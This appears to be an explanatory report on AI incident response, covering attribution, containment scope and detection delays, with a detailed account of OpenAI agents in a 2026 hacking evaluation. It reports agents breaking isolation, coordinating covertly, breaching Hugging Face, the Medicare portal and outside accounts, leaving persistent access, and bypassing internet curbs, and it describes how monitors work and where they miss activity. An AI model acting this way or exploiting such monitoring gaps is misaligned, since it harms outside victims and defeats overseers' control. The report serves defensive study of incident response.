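# Tracing an AI incident to the system responsible and stopping it without disrupting others

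## What responders must establish before they shut an AI system down

AI incident response means noticing, stopping and repairing harm that an AI system causes outside the limits its operators set. It builds on the work of computer security teams, who have long had procedures for cutting off infected machines. Much of the newer work concerns agents, which are running copies of an AI model that have a task and tools, such as a browser or a payment account, and act on their own. When agents cause harm, responders have to decide what to switch off, usually before they know much about what is happening.

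Suppose a small retailer runs twenty agents that answer suppliers, correct stock records and issue refunds. All twenty log in to the payment company with the same key, a string of characters that works like a password. The payment company reports that someone or something has used the key to send forty refunds to people who never bought anything. Its records show the key and the time of each refund, but not which agent used the key.

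The retailer can disable the key, but that stops all refunds within seconds, including those handled by nineteen agents that did nothing wrong. It can instead shut down the agent it thinks is most likely at fault, but it has a good chance of picking the wrong one. Either step may also fail to stop the incident, because the agent may have created a second key for itself, or a thief outside the company may have a copy of the first key and be able to use it without the agents.

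Before shutting anything down, responders need to establish which system is acting, whether stopping it would end the harm, and what else would stop with it. Tracing an action to the system, run or developer that produced it is called attribution, and it is only part of this work. For example, a retailer may know exactly which agent sent the refunds but not know about the second key.

### What can be stopped

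"Shutting down" an AI system can mean anything from refusing one message to withdrawing a product from every customer. Going roughly from narrow to wide, responders can stop:

- a request: one message to a model, together with the model's response
- an agent: one running copy of a model, with its task and tools
- a credential: a key, token or password that lets its holder use a service
- a run: one launched job, such as a training job or an evaluation, which may contain thousands of agents
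- a type of task: every run of one kind, for example all runs of a particular evaluation, whichever model is taking it
- a checkpoint: one saved version of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and so every agent running on that version
- a model family: a group of related checkpoints
- a shared service: software that many runs or customers use at once, such as a package store (from which programs download software components) or a network gateway
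- a whole product: everything that customers reach under one name, such as a chat application

The order is only approximate. Disabling a credential may stop one agent or, in the case of the retailer's key, all twenty. Types of task and checkpoints overlap, but neither contains the other, so blocking an evaluation leaves the model working on other jobs, and withdrawing the checkpoint leaves the evaluation running on other models.

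How much responders need to shut down depends partly on what caused the incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates system factors, such as training data or the standing instructions a developer gives to every copy, from contextual factors, such as a malicious web page that one agent read. If the fault lies in training, ending one agent leaves every other copy with the same tendency, so the checkpoint is the better target. If a web page caused the incident, ending the agent and blocking the page may be enough. To tell these cases apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases seldom hold such material, because reporting is voluntary and much of it is sensitive.

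### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another although their operators meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. On the way, they used an application that a customer was running on the cloud company Modal's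 systems, and a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents attacking the company's own research systems. On 20 July, after finding credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, the responders informed Hugging Face and began containment. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Its 37-page technical report and the 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood were both published on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

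OpenAI's shutdowns varied in scope. Responders ended the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked the evaluation entirely. By 23 July they had shut down all work on the family of research models, and on 29 July they found and shut down one more little-used checkpoint from that family. OpenAI has since begun building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task, which suggests its responders had no quick and dependable way to do so in July.

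### Why an AI system is harder to isolate than a server

A compromised server has an address and an owner. Taking it off the network stops whatever the intruder was doing through it, and a list of the services it hosted shows roughly what else will go down. Intruders can complicate the response by spreading to other servers, but the responder at least starts with a particular machine.

A model runs as many copies at once, and each may last only a short time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described many thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (closed-off environments in which code runs). By the time an investigator has traced an action to one copy, that copy may have finished its work while others carry on. The agents in July also passed their findings to one another, so stopping any one of them would probably have hindered the rest very little.

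Agents can also act through other people's machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents from 9 to 13 July. The agents used a third party's sandbox as their base throughout. Responders tracing the attack back from Hugging Face would have reached that sandbox first, while the model was running at OpenAI. Shutting down the sandbox might have interrupted the attack, but it would have disrupted the sandbox's owner and left the agents running.

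Responders must also establish whether there is leftover access, meaning accounts, credentials, files or programs that stay usable after the agent that made them has stopped. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face, agents in a separate OpenAI evaluation found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a package store, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI reports that the later agents were running on a different model. Stopping all the original agents on 13 July would therefore not have prevented the new breach unless somebody had also cleared out the store. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) makes the more general point that an agent's side effects build up over many steps and several tools, which complicates both containment and recovery.

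Responders must also avoid disrupting unrelated users. Many of OpenAI's research workloads reached the package store through one shared credential, by design, which put them in much the same position as the retailer's agents. Japan's AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) names deciding how much to halt as one of the main problems in responding to AI incidents. It sorts AI systems by whether an organisation can observe what the system is doing and whether it can control it. It argues that organisations take excessive countermeasures when they can control a system but not observe it, and that not knowing how far an incident reaches can lead them to suspend an entire system. The argument is conceptual and not based on a count of real incidents, but it fits the retailer, which cannot tell its twenty agents apart and so has to stop them all to be sure of stopping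 the right one.

Responders may struggle to confirm that a stop worked. Engineers can check a repair to ordinary software by replaying the failure, but a model can respond differently to the same input. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* therefore advises against relying on a single clean test and recommends a watch period after each stage of repair.

### Where the questions fall in incident response

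Security teams already work through a sequence of stages when they respond to an incident, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known guidance on it. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), sorts the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself and include the familiar stages.

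| Stage | What responders do | What they need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Find suspicious activity and decide whether it amounts to an incident | Whether there is anything to trace |
| Analyse | Reconstruct the events, their causes and how far they spread | Which system is acting |
| Contain | Keep the harm from continuing or spreading, before anyone repairs the causes | Whether stopping that system would end the harm, and what else would stop |
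| Remove | Delete harmful programs, disable accounts, close the flaws | Whether leftover access would let the harm resume |
| Recover | Restore systems and confirm that they work normally | What can safely start again |

NIST distinguishes containment from eradication, its term for removal. The distinction matters here because shutting a system down only contains the incident. After the retailer shuts down the right agent, it still has to find a second key.

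Responders most easily misjudge an incident's scale during the analysis stage. Nelson and colleagues call determining an incident's magnitude "often one of the most challenging aspects of incident response" and tell responders to search other possible targets as well as the known ones. If the search is superficial, the incident can continue indefinitely in places nobody has checked.

The stages of incident response also overlap. NIST's previous handbook, from 2012, drew them as a circle, when most incidents were narrow and a team could finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Microsoft puts containment before investigation, and wants staff to have at least one containment measure they can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, whether or not they know the root cause. Waiting can produce more evidence, because the intruder continues to act.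 Nelson and colleagues allow for this but warn that the delay can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain further access. Responders therefore often have to choose what to stop before they have fully identified the system responsible.

The whole sequence can be quick when the questions are easy to answer. Xiao and colleagues built a system called AIR that carries it out inside a single agent. After the agent uses a tool, AIR has it check for signs of an incident. If there are any, the agent repairs the damage with its own tools and ends the task, and AIR adds a rule to block similar plans in future. In tests on three kinds of agent, detection rates were above 90%, and rates of successful repair and prevention were above 95%. But because the check runs inside the agent, nobody has to find out which agent acted, and only one task stops. The method also relies on the misbehaving agent to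 repair the damage. The retailer has only a telephone call and a shared key to go on, so it has much more to establish before it can shut anything down.

### Putting numbers on the answers

Since the answers arrive as estimates, it helps to give each one a quantity.

Attribution confidence, written p, is the probability that the suspected system is the source of the harm. The payment records don't distinguish between the retailer's twenty agents, so if one of them is certainly at fault, p is 5% for any particular agent and 100% for all twenty together. If the retailer allows a 10% chance that a thief has the key, those figures fall to 4.5% and 90%. Suspecting all twenty agents instead of one raises p without any new evidence about who sent the refunds.

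The stopping effect, s, is the share of further harm that a shutdown would prevent if the suspected system is the source. Suppose the agent at fault has already scheduled a third of the remaining refunds with the payment company, and these will go out even if the agent is shut down. Shutting it down prevents the other two-thirds, so s is about 67%. Better evidence about which agent is responsible would not raise s, because the scheduled refunds will go out unless someone finds and cancels them.

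The disruption cost, c, is the hourly cost of a shutdown to work and users unconnected with the incident. If each agent does $40 worth of useful work an hour and one of them is at fault, shutting down all twenty costs the retailer the work of nineteen, or $760 an hour. Shutting down one agent costs $40 an hour if it is the wrong one, and nothing on this measure if it is the one at fault. The harm a shutdown is expected to prevent shrinks as p or s falls, and responders have to weigh it against c for every hour the shutdown lasts.

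## Noticing the activity and measuring the delay

A shutdown prevents only future harm, so it prevents less the longer responders take to order it. Suppose the retailer's faulty agent sends five false refunds an hour. If the payment company calls after the fortieth, the agent has been sending them for eight hours. If staff then take two hours to check the answering machine and another hour to decide whether to disable the key, the agent sends fifteen more.

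Responders can divide the delay into four intervals:

- first action to alert (the detection delay): the time before a monitor, an employee or an outsider raises the alarm
- alert to review: the time before a person starts to examine the alert
- review to stop: the time before responders halt the activity
- stop to notice: the time before the people or organisations affected hear about it

Detection is slow when nobody monitors the kind of work the agent is doing, or when the monitors look for the wrong traces. An alert waits for review if it lands in an unattended inbox or arrives among hundreds of others. Responders are slow to stop a run when they cannot tell whether it caused the incident, lack the authority or the tools, or believe that something else will stop it. A company gives notice late when it wants to finish its investigation first or does not know whom to contact.

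Any delay before the agent is stopped adds to the harm it does. Notifying victims late also leaves them exposed, because they cannot replace a stolen password or fix a flaw they don't know about. The order of these steps can vary. A developer may warn a victim before stopping the agent, or the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did with the July intrusion, which it disclosed three days before OpenAI's alert.

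### Three incidents compared

Enough dates are public to compare three incidents, all of which involved OpenAI's agents. Clock times are in UTC.

| Interval | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Training run, 20 September 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action to alert | 54 days (18 June to 11 August) | About 15 minutes | 7 days 20 hours (11 July, 16:07, to 19 July, 12:03), though the alert concerned later activity |
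| Alert to review | None: staff found the activity while reviewing past runs | 3 minutes | 5 hours 34 minutes for the review and the start of the stop together (17:37) |
| Review to stop | None: no run left to stop | About two and a half hours | Included above |
| Stop to notice | 30 days from discovery to the email to the government (10 September), 14 more to the public announcement (24 September) | Public report within a week | One day to tell Hugging Face (20 July), one more to tell the public |

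Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public medical spending. The portal holds aggregate figures, not patients' histories. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found it only in August, when the Hugging Face incident in July led the company to review earlier training and evaluation runs. The 54-day delay therefore measures how long OpenAI took to look. Without the Hugging Face incident, the breach might have stayed hidden for much longer.

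The measured interval between discovery and notice depends slightly on the time zone used. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, times OpenAI's email to the government at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in eastern Australia, when it was still 9 September in UTC. Using a single time zone for every date shortens the gap between discovery and notice from 30 days to 29, and the gap between breach and notice from the 84 days given in Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) to 83. A day hardly matters here, but in an incident that lasts hours, mixing time zones could make an alert appear to come before its cause.

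OpenAI explains the month's wait in *How we will do better for Australia*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had meant to give agencies a detailed account once it had completed its investigation, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. When OpenAI did write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, it used an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day. They began work on the message at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, 35 and a half hours after OpenAI sent it. The two organisations had their first technical conversation on 22 September.

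By August the agent's run had ended, so OpenAI had nothing to stop, but the portal was still open to attack. Information Age reports that Services Australia's security team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used it. Anyone else who found the flaw during those 88 days could have used it. For about a third of that time, OpenAI knew about the breach but the agency did not.

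The detection delay was far shorter in the training run of 20 September. OpenAI had intended the agent to work without live internet access, but it found a way to reach the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor flagged the activity within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

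The run then continued for about two and a half hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, explains that staff had expected the run to stop automatically. When it did not, they were unsure whether it should have stopped, and eventually ended it by hand. Roughly nine-tenths of the delay came after a human had begun to look. An automatic stop that fails without anyone realising can be worse than having none, because responders may hold back, believing it has already worked. OpenAI afterwards paused other work on its most capable models.

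### The July alerts

The Hugging Face figure in the table makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package store inside OpenAI's research systems. The alert did not concern the intrusion into Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier, and responders did not link the two until 20 July. OpenAI lists no alert for the intrusion itself. If its agents had not triggered an alert after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the intrusion from Hugging Face, or not at all.

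The detection delay also changes with the choice of first harmful action. OpenAI's timeline contains several candidates, and each gives a different delay before the alert on 19 July:

| Possible starting point | Time (UTC) | Delay before the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first reach the public internet from the rebuilt package store | 8 July, 00:06 | 11 days 12 hours |
| Agents first run code in a customer's application on Modal | 9 July, 08:30 | 10 days 4 hours |
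| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 7 days 20 hours |

The detection delay varies by more than three and a half days depending on which action it is measured from, so a quoted delay means little without that starting point.

OpenAI's responders took another 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the evaluation runs. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the delay could in principle have left responders unable to follow what happened next. Beginning to stop the runs did not undo any of this, and responders deleted the new administrator account more than seven hours later, at 00:55 on 20 July.

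There had been earlier warnings. Staff examined an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. The package store failed late on 4 July under the volume of agents' activity, and an alert the next day led responders to discover that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. Agents had held that control for about nine days, since 26 June. Responders took the store offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that agents in separate runs were communicating, or what that implied.

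Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, describes this pattern as detection without decisive escalation. The July 5 alert came three days before agents reached the internet again and six days before they entered Hugging Face's systems. Responders correctly identified the problem as a broken service with a security flaw, and repaired it. An earlier alert would not have helped much unless responders had also reached a different conclusion about what was causing the damage.

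### What each source of warning can see

Security tools record network connections, logins, and changes to accounts and machines. They detect the effects of an agent's actions regardless of its intent and without access to its reasoning. Scientific American reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, caught an incident in its own cyber testing when general monitoring detected unusual network traffic.

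Their weakness is that they record what happened but not whether anyone had permitted it. Raftari points out that an exploit can look the same against a simulated target as against a real service, and that an agent may be able to reach a system over the network without being allowed to attack it. This makes hacking evaluations particularly hard to monitor, since the agents have been asked to behave suspiciously. Security tools also mainly cover their owner's network. In July, once the agents were working from a sandbox elsewhere, much of their activity took place on machines that OpenAI's tools did not monitor.

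Reasoning monitors are AI models that read an agent's written reasoning and tool use as it works. They can catch a plan before it has any effect. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system OpenAI set out on 29 October. Classifiers that take little compute first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If anything looks suspicious, an investigating agent reads the available transcripts and reconstructs the events. For sensitive work, OpenAI also has the system compare the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, which helps catch some of what either kind of monitoring would miss alone.

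The classifiers will miss some cases, so OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. If an agent produced twenty unflagged pieces of traffic, each sampled independently, the reviewing model would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one, though it would still have to recognise the problem. Traffic from training runs of the most advanced models bypasses the classifiers and goes directly to the reviewing model.

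The timing of the checks adds to the detection delay. On those training runs, OpenAI has the reviewing model check an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. An agent that works for hours within one turn may therefore do a lot before the first check. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart, which would limit that part of the delay to roughly 30 minutes.

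A monitor's speed matters only if the monitor is running, and OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors for this kind of misbehaviour were inactive during the July evaluations. METR and Redwood Research later estimated that the monitoring system could cover between 75% and 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models (CNA, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*). The estimate applies to the system as it was on or before 21 July (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*), and OpenAI has expanded it since. By 18 November, the company said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

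Reasoning monitors also depend on models that reason legibly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes out its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing it down. A security tool would record the same network connection in both cases.

People outside the developer can notice effects that its own tools missed. In May 2026 agents began exchanging messages on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE dates their first successful edit to 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages, so the wiki's detection delay was between one and six weeks. The public heard about it in September, when Fortune (2026) covered a report by independent researchers who found more than 15,000 edits by agents.

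The moderator could see the edits and had good reason to object to them, but could not see or end the runs behind them. Deleting the pages did not stop the activity, because one agent posted a workaround for the others. A complaint can shorten the developer's detection delay only if the person affected works out where to send it and someone there reads it. A victim may also notice nothing to complain about, as the Medicare breach shows.

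Developers can also search old records, as OpenAI did in August. Such a search can find incidents that every live monitor missed, but only in the records it includes. Anthropic's first company-wide review of its evaluations missed an incident from January 2026 because the review left out some sessions. According to Raftari, the company found the incident when it examined those sessions, and disclosed it on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

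### How long incidents usually take to surface

The three OpenAI cases might be unusual, and an audit from September 2026 offers a wider comparison. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects public reports of AI agents that exceeded, or tried to exceed, the scope their operators allowed. The search covered January 2025 to 26 September 2026 and used research archives, publications from developers and safety institutes, and two incident databases. Bouke stopped searching after two successive rounds found nothing new. Incidents counted only if they had a primary source, such as the developer's own report or a government document.

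That left 22 incidents. Twelve took place during evaluations and six during internal tests. In three more, agents in training or evaluation reached public services, and only one incident involved a deployed system. Bouke read the primary source in full for 18 of the incidents and relied on quotations in secondary sources for the other four. A second reader, working blind, rechecked three of the answers for every incident, but not the dates.

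Most of the events happened between April and July 2026, and most of the disclosures came between July and September. In the 19 of 22 cases where Bouke lists a month for both, the median gap is three months, with a range from less than a month to eleven months. The median stays the same if we leave out two experiments that researchers had designed to provoke the behaviour.

The true gap is probably longer. The audit ended in September, so it leaves out recent incidents that were slow to be disclosed, such as any from June 2026 that a developer discloses in December. It also leaves out incidents that nobody ever discovers. However, several of the longest gaps come from reports that OpenAI released together in September, which reflect one company's habits more than the industry's.

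Bouke also finds that most reports on incidents in evaluations give no detection date. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a three-month gap between an incident and its report means poor monitoring or slow disclosure, which need different remedies. The missing date can sometimes be found elsewhere. In one case, an OpenAI model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file in an answer. Bouke dates the behaviour to October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered it on 25 May 2026. OpenAI therefore took about seven months to detect the behaviour and nearly four more to publish it. It has since decided to publish such reports sooner, even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour.

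### Would newer monitoring have caught the July intrusion sooner?

In its August report, OpenAI said that the reasoning monitors it was using by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. In October it added that it had replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

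OpenAI's timeline is consistent with this estimate. Thirty hours before the breach was 22:38 on 9 July if the breach began when a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data, or 10:07 on 10 July if it began with the first command on a Hugging Face server. Agents had reached the internet by 8 July, and they gained control of the machine beneath their sandbox on 9 July. An alert half an hour after the escape on the 9th would fit the estimate, and an alert on the 8th would have given more than three days' warning.

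But an alert about 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, the largest intrusion, would have come too late for one earlier victim. Agents were already running code in the customer's application on Modal at 08:30 on 9 July, at least 14 hours before either of those times.

The responders would also have needed time to act. On 19 July they took five and a half hours to begin stopping runs, and on 20 September they took about two and a half hours after the review began. Either delay would have left at least a day before the breach. Whether they would have ordered a stop at all is much less certain, given their decisions after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI now expects staff to pause activity that they cannot clear within 30 minutes, but the replay did not test whether people would follow that rule.

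OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this incident, so the replay shows that the system can catch behaviour its designers already knew about. Nobody has published an independent check of the result. The September run is better evidence of speed because the monitor flagged a new escape within 15 minutes, while the agent was still working, but it is a single case.

The published replay result also does not show how many false alarms the same system would have raised in early July. OpenAI's agents were then attempting hacking tasks as instructed, so many of their ordinary actions would have looked alarming. If several hundred alerts had arrived on the same day, a reviewer might have taken much longer than three minutes to reach the one that mattered.

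## Linking an outside event to a system from the developer's own records

An alert on a developer's own systems leaves open whether the activity behind it also harmed somebody elsewhere. A developer can face the reverse problem too, when another company reports an attack and nobody knows whether the developer's agents carried it out. In both cases the developer has records that outsiders cannot see, such as which runs were active at a given minute and what each agent did. The victim has records of the harm. Linking the two is mostly a matter of comparing them, in roughly five steps:

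1. Collect indicators from the victim. An indicator is a trace that investigators can compare across cases, such as a network address, an account name or a stolen credential.
2. Search internal records for those indicators, including any files that agents stored outside the company.
3. Line up the times, after converting both sets of records to one time zone.
4. Narrow the match from the company to a run, then to particular agents and the model they were running on.
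5. Look for evidence against the match, such as harmful actions at a time when the suspected run was idle.

The retailer could do most of this in an afternoon. If the payment company sends the times of the forty false refunds, the retailer can check which of its twenty agents were running at each one. An agent that was off during ten of the refunds did not send those ten, unless it had scheduled them earlier. OpenAI had to do the same with tens of thousands of agents, and it didn't know at first that there was anything to compare.

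### From 17 to 20 July 2026

Hugging Face's 16 July notice gave other companies little to search for. It described a malicious dataset, instructions passed through public services, and software that appeared to be built for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved, and the notice contained no addresses, account names or other indicators.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. This was sensible, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, so nobody had to search its logs for the attacker to answer the question. OpenAI had been running a large hacking evaluation on the dates of the attack, and the evaluation fitted the attack's description. A responder who made the connection could have searched for contact with Hugging Face by runs that OpenAI intended to keep off the internet. The search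 would probably have found plenty of evidence, since METR and Redwood estimate that, by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board that agents used to communicate concerned the attack.

Responders found the connection to Hugging Face while investigating the 19 July alert, which had not pointed to it. They learned that agents had used a file on Organization 1's platform in an earlier attack on the package store, and they traced the file to a single account there that agents had been using for outside storage. OpenAI arranged to preserve the publicly accessible files as well as remove them. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files. This evidence led them to the victim, and they would have lost it if they had only deleted the files.

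OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It added that the name of OpenAI's package store server and the same Organization 1 account had both appeared in its investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same.

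OpenAI in effect followed the procedure backwards, finding indicators in its own records and taking them to the victim, Hugging Face. This worked quickly because Hugging Face had already investigated and could recognise the indicators.

### What each match proved

None of the matches would have settled the question alone.

| Match | What it shows alone | How it could arise if someone else attacked Hugging Face |
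|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored outside | Agents probably had a way into some Hugging Face accounts or systems | Agents found the credentials online and did nothing further with them |
| Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials | Both companies were concerned with the same credentials | Several people had copies, or Hugging Face replaced them as a precaution |
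| OpenAI's server name in Hugging Face's investigation | The evidence included a reference to a server at OpenAI | The name came from ordinary customer traffic, or the attacker copied it from somewhere |
| The same Organization 1 account in both investigations | Both companies had found the same outside storage | Another attacker had the password to the account |

The innocent explanations were plausible. On 10 July an agent had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where other people could also have found them. Hugging Face's notice mentions replacing secrets as a precaution, beyond those known to be affected. The password to the Organization 1 account came from a public archive of leaked text.

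The replaced credentials would be much stronger evidence if they came from inside Hugging Face's production systems, because only an intruder or an insider should have had them. OpenAI's report does not specify whether they did. According to the report, the credentials raised the possibility of a shared incident, and the server name and the account strengthened the case.

Together, the matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, because a different attacker would have had to have the same credentials, use the same outside account and leave a reference to one of OpenAI's servers in the evidence. The matches were ample reason to name OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about which of its runs or models had taken part.

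### How the evidence combines

Investigators can put rough numbers on this reasoning by working with odds. They start with prior odds, which express how likely the suspicion was before the new evidence. They then estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the match is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

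Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its agents caused an incident, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then searches its records and finds a match that is 200 times more likely if its agents caused the incident than if they didn't. The odds become 200 to 19, and the probability is 200 divided by 219, or about 91%. If the developer finds a second, independent match that is 100 times more likely if its agents were responsible, the odds become 20,000 to 19, or about 99.9%.

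These figures are illustrative, and in a real case the ratio of 200 would be the hardest to justify. It would be about right if the true source almost always showed the match and one in 200 unrelated systems also showed it. A developer can estimate how often unrelated systems show the match by searching for the same indicator in runs that cannot have been involved, such as those that finished before the attack began. If a tenth of those runs contain it, the ratio is at most 10, and the match raises a 5% suspicion only to about 34%.

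The result also depends on the starting probability. A developer with no particular reason to suspect itself might start at 1 in 1,000. The match with a ratio of 200 would then raise the probability to about 17%, and the second match would raise it to 95%.

Investigators can multiply the ratios only if the matches are independent. In particular, if the suspicion is false, finding the first match must not make the second more likely. Two stolen credentials from the same file fail this test. Suppose an unrelated agent once downloaded a public list of leaked passwords. An investigator who finds one of the victim's credentials in the agent's files should expect to find others from the same list. If there is a 90% chance of finding the second credential even though the suspicion is false, its ratio is about 1.1, and the probability rises from 91% to 92%. An investigator who gave it a ratio of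 100 would arrive at 99.9%, understating the remaining doubt by a factor of about eighty.

The July matches overlap in a similar way. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials inside the Organization 1 account, and Hugging Face had come across the same account. If another attacker had been storing what it stole in that account, this alone could explain the credentials, their replacement and the shared account. Three rows of the table would then amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

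The server name is stronger evidence if Hugging Face found it outside the account, for example in its own network logs. OpenAI does not say where Hugging Face found it, and agents had also stored material about the package store in the account. OpenAI could resolve the doubt by checking its own records for its agents' uploads to the account. Its timeline dates the first confirmed upload to 18:59 UTC on 9 July.

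### Lining up the times

OpenAI says its agents used the Organization 1 account from 9 to 13 July, the same five days as the actions Hugging Face reconstructed. The matching dates help connect the incident to OpenAI, but they do little to identify the run responsible, since any large run that week would also match.

A closer match in timing is stronger evidence. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article by a threat intelligence firm, describes two public repositories on Hugging Face where agents had left tools and stolen files. The firm's monitoring recorded uploads from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July. The uploads began just under an hour after agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. METR and Redwood found that a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at around 01:30 on 12 July, minutes before the uploads ended.

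The internal and outside records therefore agree closely at both ends, although METR and Redwood had to reconstruct their times and warn of small errors. The firm published its record after the two companies had made the link, so it serves as a check on their conclusion.

Timing mismatches between the event and the records can be just as useful as matches. The intrusion continued through 12 July and into 13 July, after many of the agents that had coordinated it were gone. An investigator who suspected only the agents that were gone could not have explained the later actions, and would have needed to look for others still running.

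### Looking for evidence against the match

A search of internal records can also find the wrong event. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository and set up an application on Hugging Face's platform. Anyone searching OpenAI's logs in July for stolen Hugging Face credentials could have mistaken this episode for the start of the attack. But it happened in an unrelated research workload, more than six weeks before the first action that Hugging Face recovered, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two.

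The May episode should still have raised the prior odds that the July attack came from OpenAI. Agents there had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials without permission, so the company was a more likely source than a developer chosen at random.

Records of agents entering outside accounts can be misleading in the same way. Agents entered four accounts on four services during the incident, according to OpenAI's late July update, as reported in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). They used one as a relay and staging point and another for storage, but only read from the other two and did not use them against Hugging Face. Agents in other evaluations had entered a few more accounts. Finding one of those in a log would have shown that OpenAI's agents did something wrong, but would not have connected them to Hugging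 Face.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a developer's agents weren't involved if it was likely to find traces of them. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its agents caused an incident. If they were involved and the search had a 95% chance of finding traces of them, finding none lowers the probability to about 5%. If the search had only a 60% chance because some logs were missing, the probability falls to about 29%. Anthropic's first review of its evaluations, for instance, covered 141,006 sessions but was still incomplete. Raftari concludes that finding nothing is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its transcripts are complete, its logs are intact and its search can find what it is looking for, and also recommends independent validation.

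### From the company to the run

OpenAI designed its research network partly to avoid gaps in attributing network activity to models, but the shared credential for the package store made attribution harder. If a thousand runs carry the same credential, a log entry containing it is about equally likely whichever of them made the request, so the entry identifies the company but not the run.

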